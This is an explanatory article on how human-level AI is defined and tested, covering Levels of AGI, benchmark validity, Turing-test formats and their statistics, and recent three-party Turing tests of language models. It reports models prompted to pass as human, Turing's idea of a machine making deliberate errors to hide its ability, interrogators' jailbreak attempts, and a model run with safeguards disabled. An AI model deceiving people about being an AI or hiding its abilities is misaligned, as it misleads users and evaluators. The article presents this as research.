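# Testing whether a machine has reached human-level general intelligence

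## What it means for a machine to reach human level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human being's and at least as good. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Researchers still disagree about what would show that such a system exists. Turing (1950) faced the same difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about behaviour in a game of imitation, the origin of the Turing test.

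Most of the systems now in dispute are language models, which are programs that have learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers, essays and computer code. A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A harness is the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test.

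### Human-level and humanlike

Performing at human level is different from being humanlike. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic because it multiplies four-digit numbers correctly every time, which no person does. But it isn't humanlike, since it never gets tired or forgets to carry the one. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to mistype a word now and then and to pause before replying. The typing mistakes make the chatbot more humanlike, but they make its typing less accurate and don't make it better at anything.

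So "human-level" means performing as well as people do, by whatever means, and "humanlike" means behaving in the way people do, including their errors and limits. A system can have either property without the other. Most definitions of AGI concern only the level. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, made this their first principle: what counts is what a system can do, so it need not think as people think, or be conscious. (The calculator still isn't AGI on their account. It does one thing.)

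Much of the case for wanting machines to behave like people is a case for wanting them to have one more human-level skill. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes part of the trouble with current AI to the type of its failures as well as their number. A student who gets a D on a midterm notices and works harder. People monitor themselves like this all the time, which lets them recover from errors even where a machine is better at each separate step. Noticing one's own errors is an ability that a tester can measure like any other.

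### Inferring an ability from behaviour

Examiners can't directly observe a law student's understanding of contracts, so they ask questions and infer it from the answers. Testers of machines must do the same. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

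Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is named after. Bean and colleagues use the AIME, a contest for American high-school students, to show how a test can lack it. The contest forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. AIME scores alone therefore can't predict how a language model will do with large numbers, where such models struggle. Repeating the test won't reveal this gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still miss much of what it claims to cover.

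Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 32% compared models with a human baseline, so about two thirds gave no direct basis for claiming human-level performance. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article, but a fair amount of error would not change the overall pattern.

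Exams written for people may be less reliable when given to machines. A medical exam works partly because people who can answer its questions have usually also learned many skills it doesn't test, such as how to tell that a patient is frightened. A machine that answers the same questions may lack those skills. Morris and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before applying the tests to them.

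A test can supply either a criterion, which establishes that a system has the capacity being tested, or an indicator, which only makes the capacity more probable. Winning a national chess championship is a criterion of skill at chess. Owning forty chess books is an indicator, since chess players own more of them than other people do, though many owners play badly. An indicator is weaker evidence the more often systems without the capacity show it. If 90% of the systems with some capacity show a certain sign, and so do 30% of the systems without it, seeing the sign triples the odds that a system has the capacity. A probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would rise to about 43% (3 to 4), so the system would still probably lack the capacity.

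Winning a chess championship is sufficient to show skill at chess but not necessary, since some strong players never enter one, while knowing how the knight moves is necessary but far from sufficient. Proposed tests of AGI can also fail to be necessary or sufficient. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested five tasks, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. That task requires a robot body, as Morris and colleagues note, so a system could do every kind of mental work and still fail it. They also doubt that passing all five would be enough. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict, because it involves robotics, and too lax, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

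A claim to AGI is easier to refute than to confirm. A tester can refute it by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't, but no finite list of successes proves it. Morris and colleagues settle for a practical answer, a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. Once a system passes the great majority of them, including the new ones, any undiscovered failures are probably too specialised to matter.

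### The choices behind the phrase

The same paper introduced Levels of AGI, a graded scheme that many later definitions refer to. It ranks performance by percentile, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 of every 100 people in the comparison group. The comparison group is the people whose performance defines "human level" in a given test. To earn a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, while a narrow system must reach it only on its own task.

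| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
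| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Level 1 general systems, with Level 2 performance on some tasks, such as short essays. Those ratings are now out of date, but the scale is still in use. One criticism, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is that the scale grades performance finely but treats generality as all or nothing. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has separate levels for the share of human task domains that a system masters.

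"Skilled adults" is only one possible comparison group. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would count only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the "well-educated adult", according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a system to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

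A system's percentile can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose that 3% of adults can draft a sound commercial contract and that all of them do it better than everyone else. A system at the 99th percentile of all adults has only 1% of adults above it, but that 1% is a third of the people who can do the job. Among those people, the system is only at about the 67th percentile.

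*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a very demanding comparison group. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

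That definition also differs from Levels of AGI on which tasks count. Neither requires physical work, but the Institute counts only tasks with economic use. Morris and colleagues object that a focus on economic value may miss parts of intelligence such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They also treat the ability to learn new skills and the ability to know when to ask for help as prerequisites for generality.

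A definition that mentions only what a system "can do" leaves open how reliably the system must do it. The research organisation METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, the length at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Whether 80% is good enough depends on the work. If a project consists of five such tasks, each depending on the last, and failures are independent, the model finishes the whole project about 33% of the time.

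Tools and time also affect the result. A test meant to measure memory for historical events measures searching instead if the harness includes a search engine. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that this makes a model seem to gain intelligence from its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they require that human participants get the same tools. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) once allowed the human more help, using a definition based on a Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts. Time matters because a system that takes six hours to fix a bug is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

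Reports of test results often omit these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, therefore calls for developers who claim an "expert" baseline to state the participants' fields and their education or experience, along with any differences between the human test and the machine's. To interpret a result, readers also need to know how the testers ran the model, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) stresses.

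### One system under several definitions

These choices matter more because machines have what researchers call a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, traces the wording to Andrej Karpathy in 2024 and, before him, to a 2023 paper on a "jagged technological frontier".

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to illustrate jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks. On the AIME, a mathematics exam taken by strong students, the model scored 13.2, two standard deviations above the human average of 6.24. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it solved 41%, about one standard deviation below the human average of 64.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75%, so a particular weakness may not last long.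 Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), said he didn't know whether Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 were AGI, and settled on the term "Jagged AGI".

A hypothetical system scores at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on eight of ten cognitive tasks. It scores at the 5th percentile on the other two, for example planning a long project and telling when somebody is joking. For simplicity, the ten tasks also represent the ten areas of cognition that Burnell and colleagues distinguish, and the work of a single occupation.

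| Definition | Requirement on the ten tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | a mean of at least 50 | reaches human level, with 80.2 |
| Levels of AGI, if "most" means more than half | 50th percentile on six tasks for Level 2; 99th on six for Level 4 | reaches Level 4 |
| Levels of AGI, if "most" means 90% | 50th percentile on nine tasks for Level 2 | fails Level 2 |
| At or above the median in every area, adapted from Burnell and colleagues | 50th percentile on all ten | fails |
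| Forecasting Research Institute | better than the 90th-percentile professional on nine tasks | fails |

The same system rates Exceptional under the first of the two middle readings of Levels of AGI and Emerging at best under the second. In 2023, Morris and colleagues declined to fix the share of tasks a system must perform at a given level, though they expected it to be very high and probably short of 100%. The 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues treats the level of AGI as a floor under a system's abilities, with peaks above it, which also counts against this system.

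A 90% rule also has a weakness, because the result depends on what someone decides to count as one task. If we split each of the eight tasks the system can do into three and leave the two it fails whole, it succeeds on 24 of 26, or 92%, and passes. If the two failed tasks had been physical, both the Institute and Morris and colleagues would have left them out, and the system would have had a perfect score.

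Most people would fail a test that required above-median performance in every ability, because people's abilities are uneven too. If ten abilities were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it is still a minority. Because no individual is equally good at everything, Morris and colleagues compare machines with aggregates of people.

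The Forecasting Research Institute's definition goes further still, because no human could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation. It describes a machine that could match a skilled workforce, so the survey's forecasts are not estimates of when a machine will equal an ordinary person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, put the date at 2050.

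## How the Turing test works and what counts as a pass

Turing began with a party game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typewritten messages with an interrogator in another, so that their voices don't identify them. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might reply that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman, but that won't help much, since the man can write the same.

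A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played, and he offered this comparison of error rates as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" Suppose men who play the game fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100. A machine matches them if it also fools the interrogator in about 30. It doesn't have to reach 50. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, says the game with the man and the woman is part of how Turing meant to score the test, in reply to some readers who have dismissed it as an irrelevant preamble.

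The paper is less clear about whom the machine should imitate. Because the machine replaces a man who was pretending to be a woman, some commentators conclude that it must pretend to be a woman too. But later in the paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and in 1952 he described a test in which the machine pretends to be a man. Copeland therefore thinks Turing probably didn't intend the machine to impersonate a woman. The choice could affect the test's difficulty. Jones and Bergen (2026) suggest in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that the interrogator's task would be harder if a man and a machine both posed as women, because both would be lying.

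Researchers now usually run a simpler version. The interrogator questions two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to seem human, then decides which is the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it. Interrogators who can't tell the two apart will pick the machine about half the time, so the standard for passing is a 50% win rate.

A machine may have to hide what it can do to win. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before adding 34,957 to 70,764, then gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. He also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could fail the test. Copeland concludes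 that Turing was proposing a criterion for thinking rather than a definition, since a machine could think without succeeding in the game, even though success is arguably enough to show thinking.

### Turing's forecast

Turing also made a prediction that people often mistake for the test itself. He believed that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. This is equivalent to a win rate of at least 30% for the machine.

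*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures are part of Turing's prediction, not his criterion for passing. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time can still tell people from machines, though not reliably, so a machine that met the prediction would only have come close to passing.

The criterion has no time limit either. Turing mentions five minutes only in the forecast, but it has since become the conventional length of a test. When he considered simply trying the experiment and compiling statistics, he answered that he was asking whether any imaginable digital computer could do well, not how well the computers of 1950 would do.

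### One witness or two

Many experiments have used a two-party format, in which the interrogator chats with one witness, who may be a person or a machine, and then decides which it is. Testers count how often interrogators judge the machine to be human. In the three-party format, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine, knowing there is one of each, and has to decide which is the person.

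The two formats can give very different results for the same machine. Suppose we score how human each witness seems in a conversation. Real people average 7 points and the machine averages 6, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. In a two-party test, an interrogator who answers "human" whenever the score is above 5 will accept the machine 69% of the time. In a three-party test, the interrogator picks whichever witness seems more human, and the machine wins only 36% of the games. The three-party interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person, whereas the two-party interrogator has only a personal idea of how people write.

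A two-party result needs a human baseline. The 69% is less impressive given that the same interrogator would accept real people as human 84% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

Knowing the base rate, the proportion of witnesses who are human, also helps the interrogator. In a two-party test, a trusting interrogator can call every witness human, which makes any program seem to imitate people perfectly. A suspicious one can call every witness a machine, which makes any program seem to fail completely. Neither interrogator has distinguished humans from machines. This can't happen in a three-party test, because calling one witness human means calling the other a machine.

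Jones and Bergen expect the three-party format to be more demanding for the machine overall than the two-party format, even though the interrogator has to run two conversations at once and so has less time to probe each witness. They also argue that it supports a stronger conclusion. A machine that wins half its three-party games is indistinguishable from a person, at least to those interrogators under those conditions, whereas doing well in a two-party test shows only that it is easy to mistake for one.

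### The statistics of a pass

A machine that interrogators can't detect will rarely win exactly half its games, just as a fair coin rarely gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses. Testers therefore check whether the win rate is reliably below 50% by calculating the one-sided p-value, the probability that guessing would produce a win rate as low as the one observed or lower. The machine passes unless this probability is under 5%, a common threshold, in which case testers conclude that interrogators can tell the difference.

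Suppose a machine wins 45 of 100 games. Guessing would produce 45 wins or fewer about 18% of the time, so the result is compatible with chance and the machine passes. With 38 wins it would fail, because guessing would produce a score that low only about 1% of the time. A machine needs at least 42 wins in 100 games to pass.

A machine passes in this sense when the test fails to find a difference, which can happen simply because the test is too small. In a test of 20 games, a machine can pass with only 6 wins, even though interrogators identified it correctly in the other 14.

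| Games | Machine's wins | Win rate | One-sided p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.13 | passes |
| 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.002 | fails |
| 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.01 | fails |
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.18 | passes |
| 1,000 | 450 | 45% | below 0.001 | fails |

A machine with the same win rate can pass a small test and fail a larger one. For example, a machine that would fool interrogators in 35% of its games in the long run has about a 75% chance of passing a 20-game test and about a 9% chance of passing a 100-game test. The developer of such a machine could therefore make a pass more likely by recruiting fewer interrogators.

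Wellyanto and colleagues obtained this result, 7 wins in 20, and didn't call it a pass. They had built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages, and asked friends and colleagues to pick out the real author, which they did in 13 rounds. The paper's p-value of 0.26 is twice the one in the table because it counts unusually high results as well as unusually low ones. The researchers treat the win rate as only suggestive, since 20 rounds could reveal only a large difference. A 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run win rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 15% to about 59%.

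Interrogators who click at random will give any program a win rate near 50%, however many games they play. Testers can check for this by including a weak control, a program that attentive interrogators ought to catch. Suppose the tested machine wins 45 of 100 games and the control wins 20 of 100. The interrogators were clearly paying attention, because guessing would almost never give the control a score that low. If the control had won 47, the testers would have learned nothing about either program. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as their control.

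A weak control shows that the interrogators can detect a crude program, but they might still miss a subtle difference. It also doesn't make the estimated win rate more precise. The 45 wins in 100 are compatible with a long-run win rate between about 35% and 55%, and only more games will narrow that range.

Testers don't have to rely on a null result if the machine reliably wins more than half its games. Guessing would produce 62 or more wins in 100 games only about 1% of the time, so if the machine wins 62, the interrogators weren't choosing at random. A small test no longer favors the machine either, because it would need to win 15 of 20 games to reach significance at the 5% level. Jones and Bergen also tested for such a result, though they noted that they knew of nobody who had made it a requirement for passing. A machine that wins 62% of its games isn't strictly indistinguishable from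 people, however, because the interrogators are responding to some difference between the witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

### Early programs and contests

ELIZA makes a useful control partly because people have overestimated it for so long. Joseph Weizenbaum published the program in 1966. It follows simple rules, and its best-known script, DOCTOR, plays a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. People still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum hadn't built it to pass Turing's test, and Wellyanto and colleagues note that he objected when others treated it as a candidate.

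PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby developed in the early 1970s to imitate a patient with paranoia, underwent tests modelled on Turing's. This character made the task easier because a reader may take an evasive or irrelevant answer from such a patient as a symptom, while the same answer from an ordinary witness would look like a fault in the program. ELIZA had a similar advantage in playing a therapist, since people don't expect therapists to talk about themselves.

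Hugh Loebner turned the test into an annual contest, launched in 1990. Judges in the Loebner Prize typed to a program and a person at the same time and tried to tell which was which. The program they found most humanlike won a prize, so a program could win each year without coming close to passing the test. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called the contest a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field.

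The most widely reported claim of a pass before language models came from a 2014 University of Reading event, where a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced judges it was human 33% of the time in five-minute conversations. This is a pass only if the criterion is Turing's forecast of what a machine would do by about 2000. A 33% win rate over 100 three-party games would be a clear failure, with a p-value below 0.001.

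Even that is doubtful because Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine writing in his second language. Judges could therefore excuse strange sentences and gaps in general knowledge that might have made them suspicious of an adult native speaker. The persona didn't break any rule, since witnesses may lie about themselves, but it narrowed the range of human conversation that the program had to imitate. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom The Daily Dot quoted at the time, also complained that naive judges are easy to fool in five minutes.

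### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 goes to charity, either to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

The two men agreed on a much longer test than the one at Reading. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviewing, and a session consists of at least three trials. All the candidates try to seem as human as they can and may invent a life story. Neither the judges nor the human candidates may use machine intelligence to enhance their own.

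A committee of three chooses the judges and the human candidates. Its members are Kurzweil or his representative, Kapor or his representative, and a third person who holds a middle position. Kapor's side has a say in choosing the judges, which matters because his prediction assumes a smart judge determined to expose the machine. Kurzweil also assumes competent judges.

The computer must meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

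The verdicts alone would be a weak test. A judge who knows that exactly one of the four candidates is a computer, but is only guessing which, will clear the computer three times out of four. With three such judges, the computer would meet the condition about 84% of the time. The ranking condition is harder to satisfy. Even a computer that nobody could tell from the people would be no more likely than each of them to finish in the top half, so it would fail this condition in up to half of all trials. The rules don't specify how to combine the results of several trials, and leave such details to the committee.

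Three judges and three trials give only nine verdicts on the computer, far too few to establish a 50% win rate by the statistics above, so the bet relies on the depth of the questioning instead. Two hours give a judge time to return to an earlier answer, check whether a life story is consistent, and follow up anything that seems odd. A program that can seem human for five minutes by using small talk and a few spelling mistakes would have to do so for 24 times as long with each of the three judges.

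Goostman didn't settle the bet, because its five-minute test didn't meet these terms. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil hadn't conceded and that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The bet still appears unsettled in October 2026. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on Metaculus whether a machine would pass under the bet's rules before 2030, and in October 2025 they put the chance at 85%.

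## Results of Turing tests with language models

In May 2026, Jones and Bergen reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B had passed a three-party Turing test. All three were given a persona prompt, written instructions telling a model what sort of person to imitate. When GPT-4.5 and LLaMA took the test without one, student interrogators could tell them from people. A pass therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, group of interrogators and time limit. Researchers who changed these conditions have often got a different result.

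### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, then repeated the experiment with 158 people, average age 39, from Prolific, a service that supplies paid participants for online studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app and sent the first message in each. No message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies, depending on the length of the messages, because instant answers would have revealed which witness was the machine. At the end the interrogator chose which witness they thought was human, rated their own confidence and typed a reason.

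The 1,023 games were short. Interrogators could stop before the five minutes were up, and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, or about four questions and four answers.

| System | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
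| LLaMA without persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 won reliably more than half its games among both the students and the Prolific participants. LLaMA did the same on Prolific. These passes therefore don't depend on a failure to detect a difference from a 50% win rate. LLaMA's pass among the students is much weaker evidence. It won 49 of 108 games, and guessing would produce 49 or fewer wins about 19% of the time. That is enough for a pass, but the result is also compatible with a long-run win rate as low as about 36%.

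Jones and Bergen offer an explanation for how a machine can be picked as human more often than humans are. They say interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines write, and a machine can fit their idea of human writing better than a real person does. The human witnesses also had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have equalled GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

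Interrogators' expectations of machines also helped ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona. Some interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human explained that the witness was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They were expecting a polite, helpful assistant, and ELIZA doesn't behave like one.

### What the persona prompt added

The prompt without a persona stated that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions given to human participants, a description of the interface, news from after the model's training ended, and local facts such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses in San Diego. The persona prompt added a character, a young and rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5's overall win rate was 37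 percentage points higher and LLaMA's was 18 points higher.

Jones and Bergen picked this prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The win rates therefore show what a model can do with a carefully chosen prompt, and the model might do worse with an arbitrary persona.

Without the persona, both models clearly failed among the students. On Prolific they technically passed, but each played only about 70 games. GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 games there, and it would have failed if it had won the same share of 147 games, the number its persona version played.

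GPT-4o's record also varies a great deal. Jones and Bergen cite an earlier two-party experiment in which interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time when it had a persona, whereas it won only 21% of the three-party games without one. (The format changed along with the prompt, so the persona can't take all the credit.)

I think most readers would accept that giving a model a prompt isn't cheating, though one could object that a model which needs a prompt from its testers hasn't passed the test. Jones and Bergen reply that every program depends on human instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the prompted behaviour into a model, which would then not need the prompt.

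They concede that the failures matter. A model told to seem human, but not how, mostly didn't work out how to do it. The people who wrote the persona prompt supplied that knowledge.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to keep their own knowledge out of the prompt. They described their planned experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt for the machine witness. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who wants to seem ordinary rather than clever or helpful. The character writes incomplete sentences, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question, and avoids lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added one instruction to keep answers about as long as the human witness's.

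With this prompt, ChatGPT 5.2 passed a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. A newer model could evidently describe what makes a witness seem human, though a person still had to ask it to. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the extra instruction may also have helped the model, because it removed length as a clue.

Of the 36 interrogators who completed the test, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 picked the model, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the model would fail, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Earlier imitation games between people had also shown that even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

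This test was small. Excluding undecided games, the model won 16 of 33, and 12 would have been enough to pass. The test also had no weak control such as ELIZA, so the total alone can't rule out that the interrogators were careless. The clues they relied on are better evidence that they were paying attention.

### Clues that worked and clues that misled

In Finland, interrogators who judged by the style of the language were wrong much more often than they were right. Sixteen of them cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in 23 exchanges altogether. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, which is worse than random guessing would do. In the earlier games between people, language style had been the most accurate clue, because human outsiders tend to get the local way of speaking wrong.

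Interrogators did better with other clues. Those who relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, were right somewhat more often than wrong. So were those who looked for known habits and limits of language models, although there were only 24 such exchanges and the result falls just short of statistical significance. Overall accuracy was therefore at chance level partly because good and bad clues offset each other. Interrogators who learned that a model can write colloquial Finnish might identify the same model with the same prompt.

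In the American games, students caught every system more often than Prolific participants did, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suspect that common ground helped, since a student can check whether a witness knows the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while Prolific participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because students were more accurate with all but one type of question. Students may also have made more convincing human witnesses. Each group supplied both its own witnesses and its own interrogators, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better witnesses from that of better interrogators.

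Most interrogators in both groups simply chatted. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. They tested awareness of the witness's surroundings, such as the weather, in 13%, and knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A game could involve several of these.)

The weather and human experiences were among the least useful subjects for interrogators to ask about. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from text full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with, so it's unclear whether teaching these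 tactics to everyone would help.

Questions about experience may work better when the interrogator has had the experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers know what those are like in some detail, so they may be harder to fool than an interrogator who asks about something like the wind, which almost anybody can describe plausibly.

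Jones and Bergen's interrogators most often based their verdicts on language style (27% of cases), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were most accurate when they relied on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness didn't know. A machine can thus be identified by showing too much knowledge, which was also the risk in Turing's arithmetic example.

### Longer games

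Five minutes may be too short to detect a good imitation. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment, with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, in which participants had to talk for at least 15 minutes. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 instead.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMA won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed. The evidence that GPT-5's win rate was above 50% was only marginal after Jones and Bergen corrected for running several tests, and LLaMA's win rate was consistent with chance.

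GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had on Prolific, but the model and the time limit both changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMA and ELIZA, which were tested at both game lengths. LLaMA's win rate on Prolific fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Both drops are consistent with extra time helping interrogators a little, but neither is large enough to rule out chance. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

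A test's length in minutes is also a poor measure of how demanding it is for the witness. The Finnish games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, but participants both asked and answered questions, and the median interrogator asked only five. An American interrogator had time for about eleven questions in 15 minutes. Neither test comes near the two-hour interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more as a next step, along with expert interrogators, rewards for correct verdicts and practice with feedback.

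### Live tests that machines failed

Language models have done much worse in other three-party tests. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators detected older models more than 90% of the time in studies by Temtsin and colleagues (2025) and Restrepo Echavarría (2025). That is a win rate below 10%, less than half of ELIZA's in the San Diego and Prolific games. The models' age may explain some of this, but the contrast with ELIZA suggests that the prompts, the interrogators or the rules of the game also mattered.

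For *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 preprint, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues built a phone app in which an interrogator questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo for between 1 and 20 exchanges. Interrogators identified the machine every time, even when the human witness deliberately tried to sound like a machine.

GPT-3.5 had several weaknesses that had little to do with conversation. It sometimes refused a question by stating that it was an artificial intelligence program. Its replies also differed in length and timing from those of a person typing on a phone, even though the researchers had capped their length and added delays. When the researchers switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, interrogators no longer identified the machine correctly every time. This test involved 28 interrogators and 188 trials of up to eight exchanges, and the interrogators' accuracy rose with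 the number of exchanges. Because the researchers changed the model and the safeguards together, the trials don't show how much of the machine's improvement came from removing the refusals.

### Spoken conversation

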